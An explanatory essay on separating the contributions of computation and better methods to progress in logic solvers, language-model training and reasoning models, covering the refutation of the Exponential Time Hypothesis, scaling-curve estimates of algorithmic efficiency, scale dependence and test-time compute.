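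Grasp solved only three more problems on a processor with more than six times the clock rate. This is less surprising given how quickly the work can grow. Suppose a method tries all 2ⁿ combinations of values for a formula with n variables, one per step. A machine that performs 10¹² steps a second completes 3.6 × 10¹⁵ steps in an hour, enough for about 52 variables. Each extra variable doubles the work, so a machine 1,000 times faster handles only about 10 more in that time.

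| Steps needed | Variables in one hour | With a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2ⁿ | 52 | 62 |
| 1.3ⁿ | 136 | 162 |

A method that needs 1.3ⁿ steps handles about 136 variables in an hour on the original machine. The 2ⁿ method would need a machine about 2 × 10²⁵ times faster to do the same.

The better method also benefits more from faster hardware. The thousandfold speed-up lets it handle 26 more variables, compared with 10 more for the other method. If a problem with n variables takes bⁿ steps, the largest n that can be handled in T steps is log T / log b, so a given increase in T adds more variables when b is smaller.

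For a problem with n variables, the better method reduces computation by a factor of (2/1.3)ⁿ, which is about 5,500 for 20 variables and about five billion for 52. If the old method needs C operations, the gain f(C) is roughly C^0.62. The improvement is therefore scale-dependent, and no single number can express it.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote several solvers in a uniform style without hardware tricks, and Fichte and colleagues tested these too. Knuth's plain DPLL solver solved 6 of the 200 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so the faster machine didn't help. His CDCL solver went from 31 on the old computer to 98 on the new one. But faster hardware can sometimes make up for a weaker method. When a separate program simplified the formulas first, DPLL on the new computer solved 45 problems, more than CDCL on the old one.

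### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 3-SAT, each clause contains at most three variables. Between 1985 and 1999, researchers reduced the number of steps that guarantees an answer for n variables from about 1.62ⁿ to 1.33ⁿ. By 2018 they had only reached about 1.31ⁿ, and this slowdown made it natural to suspect a limit.

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed one in 1999. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that there is some number c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If it is true, better methods might reduce 1.31ⁿ to 1.1ⁿ or 1.01ⁿ, but the base could never go below some fixed number greater than 1.

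The hypothesis is false. An internal Claude model found a faster algorithm on 16 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. Both results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

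2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

The O allows for a constant multiplier. √log n eventually grows faster than log log n, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n. For large enough formulas, the algorithm therefore runs in less than cⁿ time for any fixed c above 1, such as 1.01 or 1.001. It also counts all the solutions, which is harder than finding one.

"Large enough" is far beyond anything physical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains why. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of groups. Each group has a table of numbers, and every pair of groups shares some bits. The number of solutions is the sum, over every setting of the shared bits, of the product of one entry from each table. Computing this sum directly would be exhaustive search. The algorithm instead replaces the checks that groups agree on their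 shared bits with a combination of positive and negative terms that take less computation, then merges groups and repeats the process.

Each round divides the exponent by about √2 but squares the number of groups required. Starting from 100 groups, halving the exponent takes 100⁴, or 10⁸, groups. Reducing it to a quarter takes 10³², and reducing it to an eighth takes 10¹²⁸, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

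Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, as published, would overtake the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT only at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. Refining the details reduces this to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). More careful engineering won't make the crossover practical, because Majdoddin finds that no algorithm in a broad family of this kind could outperform those methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

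Stefan Szeider, one of the three researchers behind the Time Leap experiment, checked OpenAI's algorithm the day after its announcement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he calculates that one version tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and that the other needs even larger formulas. On any problem that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm is no faster than exhaustive search. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL in practice.

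The theoretical consequences are also limited. The result does not lead to a faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. As Fortnow points out, translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables, so the best known method still takes about 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

Hundreds of other proofs that a problem is hard assume ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these results survive in slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis, from 1990, that the new algorithms don't contradict. Where ETH implied that an algorithm needs about 2^(cn) steps, the older hypothesis typically still rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^0.99) steps. The loss is small, since n^0.99 is 933 when n is 1,000.

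### Worst cases and actual problems

In the worked example, even a 1.3ⁿ method running for an hour on a very fast computer can't guarantee an answer beyond about 136 variables. Yet solvers routinely handle formulas thousands of times larger. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a 2012 paper by Rintanen on a planning program that solved a SAT problem with 19.89 million variables, a size at which 1.3ⁿ has over two million digits. The program took 14.5 seconds and never had to undo a guess.

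The guarantee and the result are consistent because a worst-case bound covers even the hardest formula of each size. Formulas from planning or circuit design usually have a lot of structure, and guessing the value of one variable can force the values of thousands of others. CDCL exploits this, although Fichte and colleagues acknowledge that no one has a good theoretical understanding of why it works so well in practice.

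Asymptotic results describe how the work grows as problems get larger without limit. They can prove that no method will always be fast, or that one method will eventually overtake another. An engineer can't use them to predict which program will finish first on a particular formula, and choosing a 3-SAT program on that basis would currently mean choosing the wrong one.

### Does complexity limit intelligence?

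Gwern quotes two writers who use complexity theory to argue that machines can't become much more capable than people. The author Ramez Naam argues that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get larger. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% (presumably √2/2) as intelligent as itself. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argues that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, so people who work on them need never run out of work.

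*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that the efficiency of a computation matters philosophically, not only whether the computation is possible. A program that needs 2ⁿ steps soon becomes useless as n grows, no matter how intelligent its designer is.

Gwern answers Naam's calculation by noting that the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent using few resources. Myhrvold's own examples weaken his argument, since chess and Go are hard in the relevant sense and machines now play both better than any human. The refutation of ETH is an even bigger problem for his argument, because a machine found new mathematics about a problem famous for being hard for machines.

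Gwern replies more generally that the argument needs several questionable premises. One is that useful tasks require exact answers in the worst case. By 2007, researchers had found a route for a travelling salesman problem with 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. A delivery company would have little reason to pay for the remaining improvement.

Gwern disputes another premise, that solving slightly harder problems brings only slightly greater rewards. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was 2882, while the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016, which gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Human brains have about 113 times as many neurons as cats' brains, and those extra neurons have had an enormous effect on the world, even if each added less than the one before.

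Gwern also argues that a powerful agent can always get more computing resources. This is a good answer to Naam, because if difficulty grows with the square, a billion times as much computation allows a 30,000-fold improvement. But the argument is weak for truly exponential problems, since the same increase adds only about 30 variables to a 2ⁿ search. An agent then has to find a better method, accept an approximate answer or change the problem.

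Encryption is the clearest example, because cryptographers try to choose problems with no structure a solver could exploit. If an attacker has to try every key, adding ten bits to the key cancels a thousandfold speed-up. But as Gwern notes, the US National Security Agency has often avoided that search by stealing keys, intercepting computers in the post or collecting data where it isn't encrypted.

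## Training language models: how much progress is computation and how much is method

Fichte and colleagues could run a 1996 solver on a 2019 computer. The equivalent for language models would be to train a 2012 design with as much computation as a leading model gets today. That would occupy a large data centre for months and produce a poor model, so researchers train the old design at several smaller scales, fit a curve to the results and extend it.

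### Dividing up a gain

The curve plots performance against training compute, and the usual measure of performance is pretraining loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. Some loss always remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The part above this floor falls roughly as a power of the compute C:

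loss − floor = k × C^(−a)

Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for small models of the current design. If the exponent is 0.1, ten times as much compute removes about 21% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times as much compute. A modest improvement in loss can therefore be equivalent to a large increase in compute.

To measure a new method, researchers take the new model's performance, read off the old curve how much compute the old method would need to match it, and divide by the compute the new model used. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its next with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. According to the 2025 curve, the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The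 gain in efficiency is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. In terms of effective compute, with the 2025 methods as the baseline:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

10²⁶ = (3 × 10²⁵) × 3.3

Effective compute grew tenfold in a year. Extra computation and better methods contributed about equally, multiplying it by about 3.0 and 3.3 respectively.

The formula has no term for speed. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes a little over 10¹⁹ operations a second. With the same number of chips, each a tenth as fast, the run would take 1,000 days but produce the same model.

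Some improvements in method are counted as increases in compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, a way of organising part of a language model's arithmetic, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. A developer who uses it to fit more operations into the same 100 days will record an increase in compute.

### How fast methods have improved

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to the historical record. They analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on standard collections of text. Their starting point was a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022, which gives the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

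L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text get larger. Ho and colleagues then assumed that progress makes each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are rates of progress estimated from the data. Since training takes about 6ND operations, effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff, and better methods increase it at a rate of g + h.

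"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency rose nearly threefold each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period, or 4.3 powers of ten. The compute used in training grew by about seven powers of ten, so on this measure compute accounts for a little over 60% of the progress.

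Newer models were usually both larger and better designed, so the two contributions are hard to separate statistically. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of their formula. Some of these let the exponents α and β differ or change over time, and they predicted unseen results about as well as the chosen version. If the exponents did change, no single factor describes the gain.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around part of this problem by looking at models that differ in size but not in method. It first combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. It then assumes that

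ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b represents the quality of the method. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four models that Meta trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's ability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. An equal rise from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much, so the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold each year.

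The sixfold figure is a central estimate with a wide range, from 1 to 50, largely because k depends on only twelve Llama models. Llama 2 alone implies a gain of about 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 about 20. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. The formula also leaves out test-time compute. Since late 2024, models that reason at length before answering have set the new records, so some of the gain attributed to better training may come from more computation per answer.

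Catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, seems to be faster still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A developer who is catching up can copy published methods and train a model to imitate a stronger one (distillation). The sixfold estimate excludes distilled models and tracks the leading models. The 60-fold figure does not apply to models meant to do something new.

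### When the gain depends on scale

Ho and colleagues' main estimate and the sixfold estimate both rest on the assumption that a better method multiplies compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. This treats method and quantity as separable, in the sense used for chess and logic solvers. Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption with experiments.

They worked with small transformers, the design behind most current language models, and removed known improvements one at a time. Most gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to transformers from an older design, the improvements gave a gain of 7.9 times, far below 22,000. Multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, as better search and better judgement did in chess.

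Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger runs. The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), carries a running summary from one token to the next, while a transformer compares each token directly with earlier ones. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels makes the transformer about 77 times as efficient.

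The gain grows because the two curves have different slopes. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) for the old method and C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a. To match a new model trained with C operations, the old method needs a number of operations proportional to C^(b/a). The gain is that number divided by C, so it grows as C^(b/a − 1). If the slopes were equal, the exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

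A second scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two methods give similar results for small models, but Kaplan's becomes more wasteful as models grow.

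For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a gain of 352 times to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 times to the better division of compute and 2.6 times to everything else. The product is about 3,360, a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues found. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on the size of the run, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

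The figure of 352 is much less certain than the trend. None of the models in these experiments had more than 30 million parameters, so the curves extend far beyond the data, and a small error in either slope would change the figure a lot. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have done little of that work for LSTMs.

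Scale dependence can also make a method appear to improve when it hasn't. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains the same modern design every year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, the historical rate of growth. Measured against LSTMs, the method's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year (the formula above gives b/a of about 1.35). Measured against ordinary transformers, the gain stays at a factor of two, so annual growth is zero.

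### Who gets the credit?

A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a dense model uses all of them. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, the mixture-of-experts design is worth 1.1 times as much compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as much in a run of 10²⁵. Measured against the dense design, its effective compute would be 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP in the smaller run and 4 × 10²⁵ in the larger. The example shows where a simple division of progress between computation and method fails.

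| Design | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dense | 1 × 10²⁰ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Mixture of experts | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Going from the top left to the bottom right multiplies effective compute by 400,000. If the developer changes the design first, the design contributes a factor of 1.1 and the extra compute contributes about 364,000. If the developer increases compute first, compute contributes 100,000 and the design contributes 4. In powers of ten, the total gain is 5.6, of which compute alone provides 5 and the design alone provides 0.04. The remaining 0.56 appears only when the developer has both, and arithmetic gives no basis for crediting it to one rather than the other.

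Some algorithmic improvements depend on scale more than others. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives multi-query attention as an example of one that depends on it heavily, because it saves memory, which matters little in a small model but a great deal in a large one. By contrast, layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, helped the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still in common use.

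### Are the companies' own figures biased?

The size of this effect matters for a version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software while the supply of hardware stays almost fixed. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on a number r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Each round of improvement speeds up the next if r is above 1, and progress fades if r is below 1. Forecasters estimate r from past efficiency gains, which companies made while their training runs were growing quickly. Methods that depend on scale would have produced smaller gains if compute had stayed fixed, so the estimate of r is too high.

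Davidson accepts this but argues that the bias is probably small. The company in the earlier example could remove the bias by training a model with its 2026 methods and only the 10²⁵ FLOP it used in 2025. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5 rather than 3.3. Davidson guesses that companies compare their new methods with ones that are only a few months old, not with LSTMs. Compute doesn't grow much in a few months, so the gain is inflated only slightly. In the mixture-of-experts example, if the advantage rises steadily from 1.1 to 4, tripling the compute inflates the gain by only about 13%.

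The other invented figures are less reassuring. Because r depends on growth rates, we should compare the logarithms of 2.5 and 3.3, and the logarithm of 2.5 is about a quarter smaller. A correction of that size would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9 and reverse the forecast. More frequent comparisons would make the correction smaller, but we can only guess whether companies make them. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

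*Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about Gundlach and colleagues' work, draws the opposite conclusion, that an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely, or would at least be quite slow. Another objection is that an improvement that helps only large runs may look useless in a small test, so researchers without enough compute may never discover it. Better measurement can't answer this objection, since Davidson's correction applies only to methods that somebody has already found.

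Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes a middle position, that scale dependence can be part of a plausible argument for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model. This seems right, because scale dependence is strong evidence that the 22,000-fold figure doesn't describe what better ideas would achieve on fixed hardware, but it doesn't show how much they would achieve.

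### Better designs or better text?

So far, "method" has included both a model's design and the text it learns from. Patel and Han (2026) separated the two in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, using an experiment much like the one on logic solvers. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

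The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and its training data was about nine billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the recipe was OLMo 2's, an open model with a better optimiser and many other changes. The newer datasets draw on the whole web and filter it heavily, for instance with a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

Patel and Han could not compare the results by pretraining loss, because each model would have an advantage on text like its own training data. Instead, they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had the same effect as 12.0 times as much compute, and better models had the same effect as 3.7 times as much. Multiplying the two gives about 44, and data accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

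The two gains were also largely independent. Adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88% of the variance in scores, and the remaining 12% includes noise. In the logic-solver experiment, by contrast, new programs gained far more from new computers than old programs did. But the Patel and Han result comes from small runs, and it doesn't show that the gain from either the recipe or the data is independent of the amount of compute.

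Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered, because they think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, the adjustments made during training can explode or shrink to nothing, memory runs out, and communication between chips becomes too slow. A design that prevents these failures may bring no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the old design works well. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the old design may not train successfully with any amount of compute, in which case there is no compute figure for the old design to compare against and the compute-equivalent gain has no meaningful value.

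The advantage of better data may shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so junk text displaces something useful. A large model can absorb far more text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times, which produces a worse model than a larger, messier collection would. Both points suggest that the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 exaggerates the importance of data in frontier models, which use millions of times more compute. The choice of benchmarks may also exaggerate it if the newer filters favour pages that resemble exam questions.

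However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most progress in software might come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they estimate from the literature that its contribution was no more than about threefold, and they call this estimate highly uncertain.

### Where does data belong?

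Data is distinct from speed, but it overlaps with both the amount of computation and algorithmic quality. Training on more tokens takes more operations, so the amount of text helps determine the amount of computation. Replacing a billion poor tokens with a billion good ones improves the result without changing the number of operations. By the usual definition, this is a gain in algorithmic quality, since the developer gets more correct answers from the same computation.

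That definition works reasonably well for filtering. A program that removes duplicates and spam is an algorithm, and a better one can extract more from the same web pages. But the pages also contain information that no algorithm could supply. Suppose two developers train the same model with the same filter and the same amount of compute, but only one has a page that gives the date of an obscure treaty. Only that developer's model can learn the date, and the credit belongs to whoever wrote the page.

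Information is best treated as a fourth factor for knowledge tasks. Data produced a large gain in Patel and Han's question-answering tests, which fits the resource view's prediction that better information should raise scores where faster hardware would not. Their experiment can't show how much of the gain came from new facts and how much from better filtering, because the newer collections had both. For a similar reason, Chollet treats experience separately in his definition of intelligence.

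Developers can also use computation to produce or select training data. When one model writes or selects text to train another, the training compute reported for the second model usually leaves out the work done by the first. The second model then looks unusually efficient, although part of that efficiency comes from the earlier computation. Stockfish's network benefits in the same way from positions that a slower network has scored.

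### Kaplan's account of recent progress

Most of these estimates come from outside the leading companies, which rarely publish how much compute they use. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, shared the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies use pretraining loss to help decide when to hold back more capable models. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high.

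A rough calculation supports the claim about algorithms. GPT-3's training in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP used about 300 times as much. Over six years, a threefold annual gain in efficiency compounds to about 700-fold, and a sixfold gain to about 47,000-fold. On either estimate, better methods contributed more than extra compute, though only slightly more on the lower one. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' finding that compute contributed more between 2012 and 2023, when training runs were growing from a much smaller base.

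The calculation has all the problems of scale dependence, and Kaplan qualified the statement with "most." In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The original post adds that, according to a clarification on social media, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it does not omit a large second stage of training after a small first one.

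Pretraining loss also doesn't capture everything that Kaplan counts as progress. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some models with almost equal losses differ widely in ability because of reinforcement learning. An estimate of algorithmic progress based only on loss, like that of Ho and colleagues, would miss these gains. Each company also measures loss on its own text, so an outsider can compare the shapes of two companies' curves but not their heights.

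Kaplan also wrote that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible because companies need compute to test ideas and serve customers, as well as for the final training run. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

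Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each and finds a training recipe that reduces its next run from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁶. This counts as a threefold gain from a better method, but the company used 10²⁷ FLOP to find the recipe, five times as much as it saved on that run. The experiments may still have been worthwhile, since the company can reuse the recipe, but it needed computation to find the better method.

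Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this relationship, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute also increases tenfold. The exponents are only assumptions, but the formula reflects the fact that researchers have to test their ideas to find out which ones work.

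### Does this contradict the Bitter Lesson?

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) seems to give compute most of the credit for progress in AI. Sutton concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform best.

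Kaplan's statement is compatible with Sutton's essay, which is advice about which methods to choose, not a claim that methods don't matter. In terms of scaling curves, Sutton's advice is to prefer a steeper slope to a better starting point. The transformer is a nearly ideal example because its advantage over the LSTM was modest in small runs and grew with compute. Chess programs made a similar change when Stockfish's developers replaced hand-built evaluation with a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions.

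Kaplan and Sutton are also talking about different periods. Kaplan describes a few recent years in which Anthropic achieved more with training runs of moderate size. Sutton's claim is about what works over decades, and a few years of rapid efficiency gains are no evidence against it.

Careful selection of training text improved results more than model design did in Patel and Han's experiment, although it looks like the use of human knowledge that Sutton warned about. But the best selection now relies on trained classifiers rather than hand-written rules, and its benefits may fade as models grow, which is roughly what one would expect from Sutton's essay.

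Continued progress at the current rate would conflict with the view that progress depends on growing compute if companies had stopped increasing their compute for both research and training. Nobody has run that test. Anthropic's spending on compute, for example, is growing about fourfold a year.

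## Reasoning models: what more computation per answer buys

Reasoning models are language models that routinely use a lot of test-time compute, the computation spent on each answer. Before answering, they write out their working in a chain of thought, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI uses large-scale reinforcement learning on these chains to train its o-series, which began with o1 in 2024. Chess programs also play better when they search for longer, but a reasoning model has to learn in training how to use the extra time. That makes it harder to tell whether a better answer comes from more computation or from a better method.

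### Longer chains and repeated attempts

A model can use extra test-time compute serially, by writing a longer chain, or in parallel, by making many attempts and selecting one. As a rule of thumb, producing a token takes two operations per parameter in use. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so it needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. One chain of 100,000 tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, and so do ten chains of 10,000 tokens combined. The long chain takes somewhat more, because the model has more earlier text to process for each new token. With enough hardware to run all ten short chains at once, they finish in a tenth of the time. But in the long chain the model can build on an earlier result or notice an earlier mistake, while each short chain starts without the results of the others.

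Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.1. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one succeeds about 65% of the time. With 44 attempts, that rises to 99%. But something still has to identify the correct attempt. Picking one of the ten at random succeeds only 10% of the time, no better than a single attempt.

An imperfect checker helps, but its mistakes limit the gain. If it accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, each attempt might have a 10% chance of being right and accepted and a 9% chance of being wrong and accepted. Submitting the first accepted answer then succeeds about 46% of the time with ten attempts, and more attempts can't raise that above 53%. Good checkers often exist in mathematics and programming, where Lean can check proofs and automated tests can catch faulty code. Without a checker, a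 model can submit the answer it reaches most often. If it gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make it more likely to submit the wrong answer.

The 65% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that solves 10% of a set of problems might have a 10% chance on every problem, in which case ten attempts and a perfect checker would raise its score to 65%. Or it might always solve the same tenth of the problems and never the rest, in which case its score would stay at 10%. The single-attempt score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

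### What a transformer can do without writing anything down

The transformer's design gives a mathematical reason to expect serial steps to matter. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100, and a longer question gives each layer more to do without adding layers. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers provide, the model can't finish it in one pass. But the model can use each token it writes as input to another full pass, so a chain of 10,000 tokens gives it 10,000 passes in sequence.

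In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show that the computational power a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

- **No steps.** A transformer can solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC⁰, which roughly means problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is.
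- **Logarithmic steps**, or about 20 for an input of a million tokens. The limit expands slightly, to the problems a computer can solve with a very small working memory.
- **Linear steps**, or about one per token of input. The transformer can now imitate any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each.

Keeping track of shuffled cups is a task for such a machine. Five cups hide five different coins, someone reads out a long list of swaps, and the player has to say where each coin ends up. A player who writes down the new arrangement after every swap finds this easy. Without written steps, no transformer can do it for lists of every length, unless TC⁰ turns out to be the same as a class that most theorists believe is larger. (The Exponential Time Hypothesis was an unproved assumption too, so some caution is sensible.)

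As with logic solvers, a result about inputs of unlimited length may have little bearing on inputs of ordinary length. Swaps can be combined in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so 1,000 swaps take only about 10 rounds of combining. A network with 100 layers should be deep enough for any list short enough for a person to read aloud. The theorem doesn't show that today's models fail at such tasks for lack of steps, and a model might fail because it didn't learn this method in training.

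Other problems may have no such shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making requires steps that depend on one another and can't be done efficiently in parallel. If so, ten thousand short chains can't replace one long one on these problems, even if they use more computation in total. The paper also shows that diffusion models can't solve inherently serial problems, even though they produce an output by refining random noise over many rounds.

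*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) applies the hypothesis to tasks such as repeatedly improving a program and fixing its bugs. It notes as a practical obstacle that current hardware suits highly parallel work, and that long serial computations are close to its worst case.

All these results concern the number of steps, regardless of how long each one takes. At 50 tokens a second, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes 200 seconds. At 1,500 tokens a second, the same model can write the same chain in under seven seconds and reach the same answer. The theory therefore doesn't support counting speed as part of intelligence. But it does show that the total number of operations, the usual measure of how much a system computes, is incomplete, because two systems can perform the same number of operations while only one performs enough of them in sequence.

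### From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The best-known early demonstration of test-time compute used ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's puzzle tests, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The lower-compute run took six samples per puzzle and the higher-compute run took 1,024, so nearly all the extra computation was parallel.

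The extra compute roughly halved o3's error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. A 172-fold increase is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added an average of 1.6 percentage points to the score. That was a lot of compute for the gain, and other ways to improve soon became available. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in that year's competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. A model with 76 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 as many as GPT-3, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

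ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in its own standard setup and in one adapted to OpenAI's models.

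| Reasoning effort | Standard setup: score | Standard setup: cost | Adapted setup: score | Adapted setup: cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
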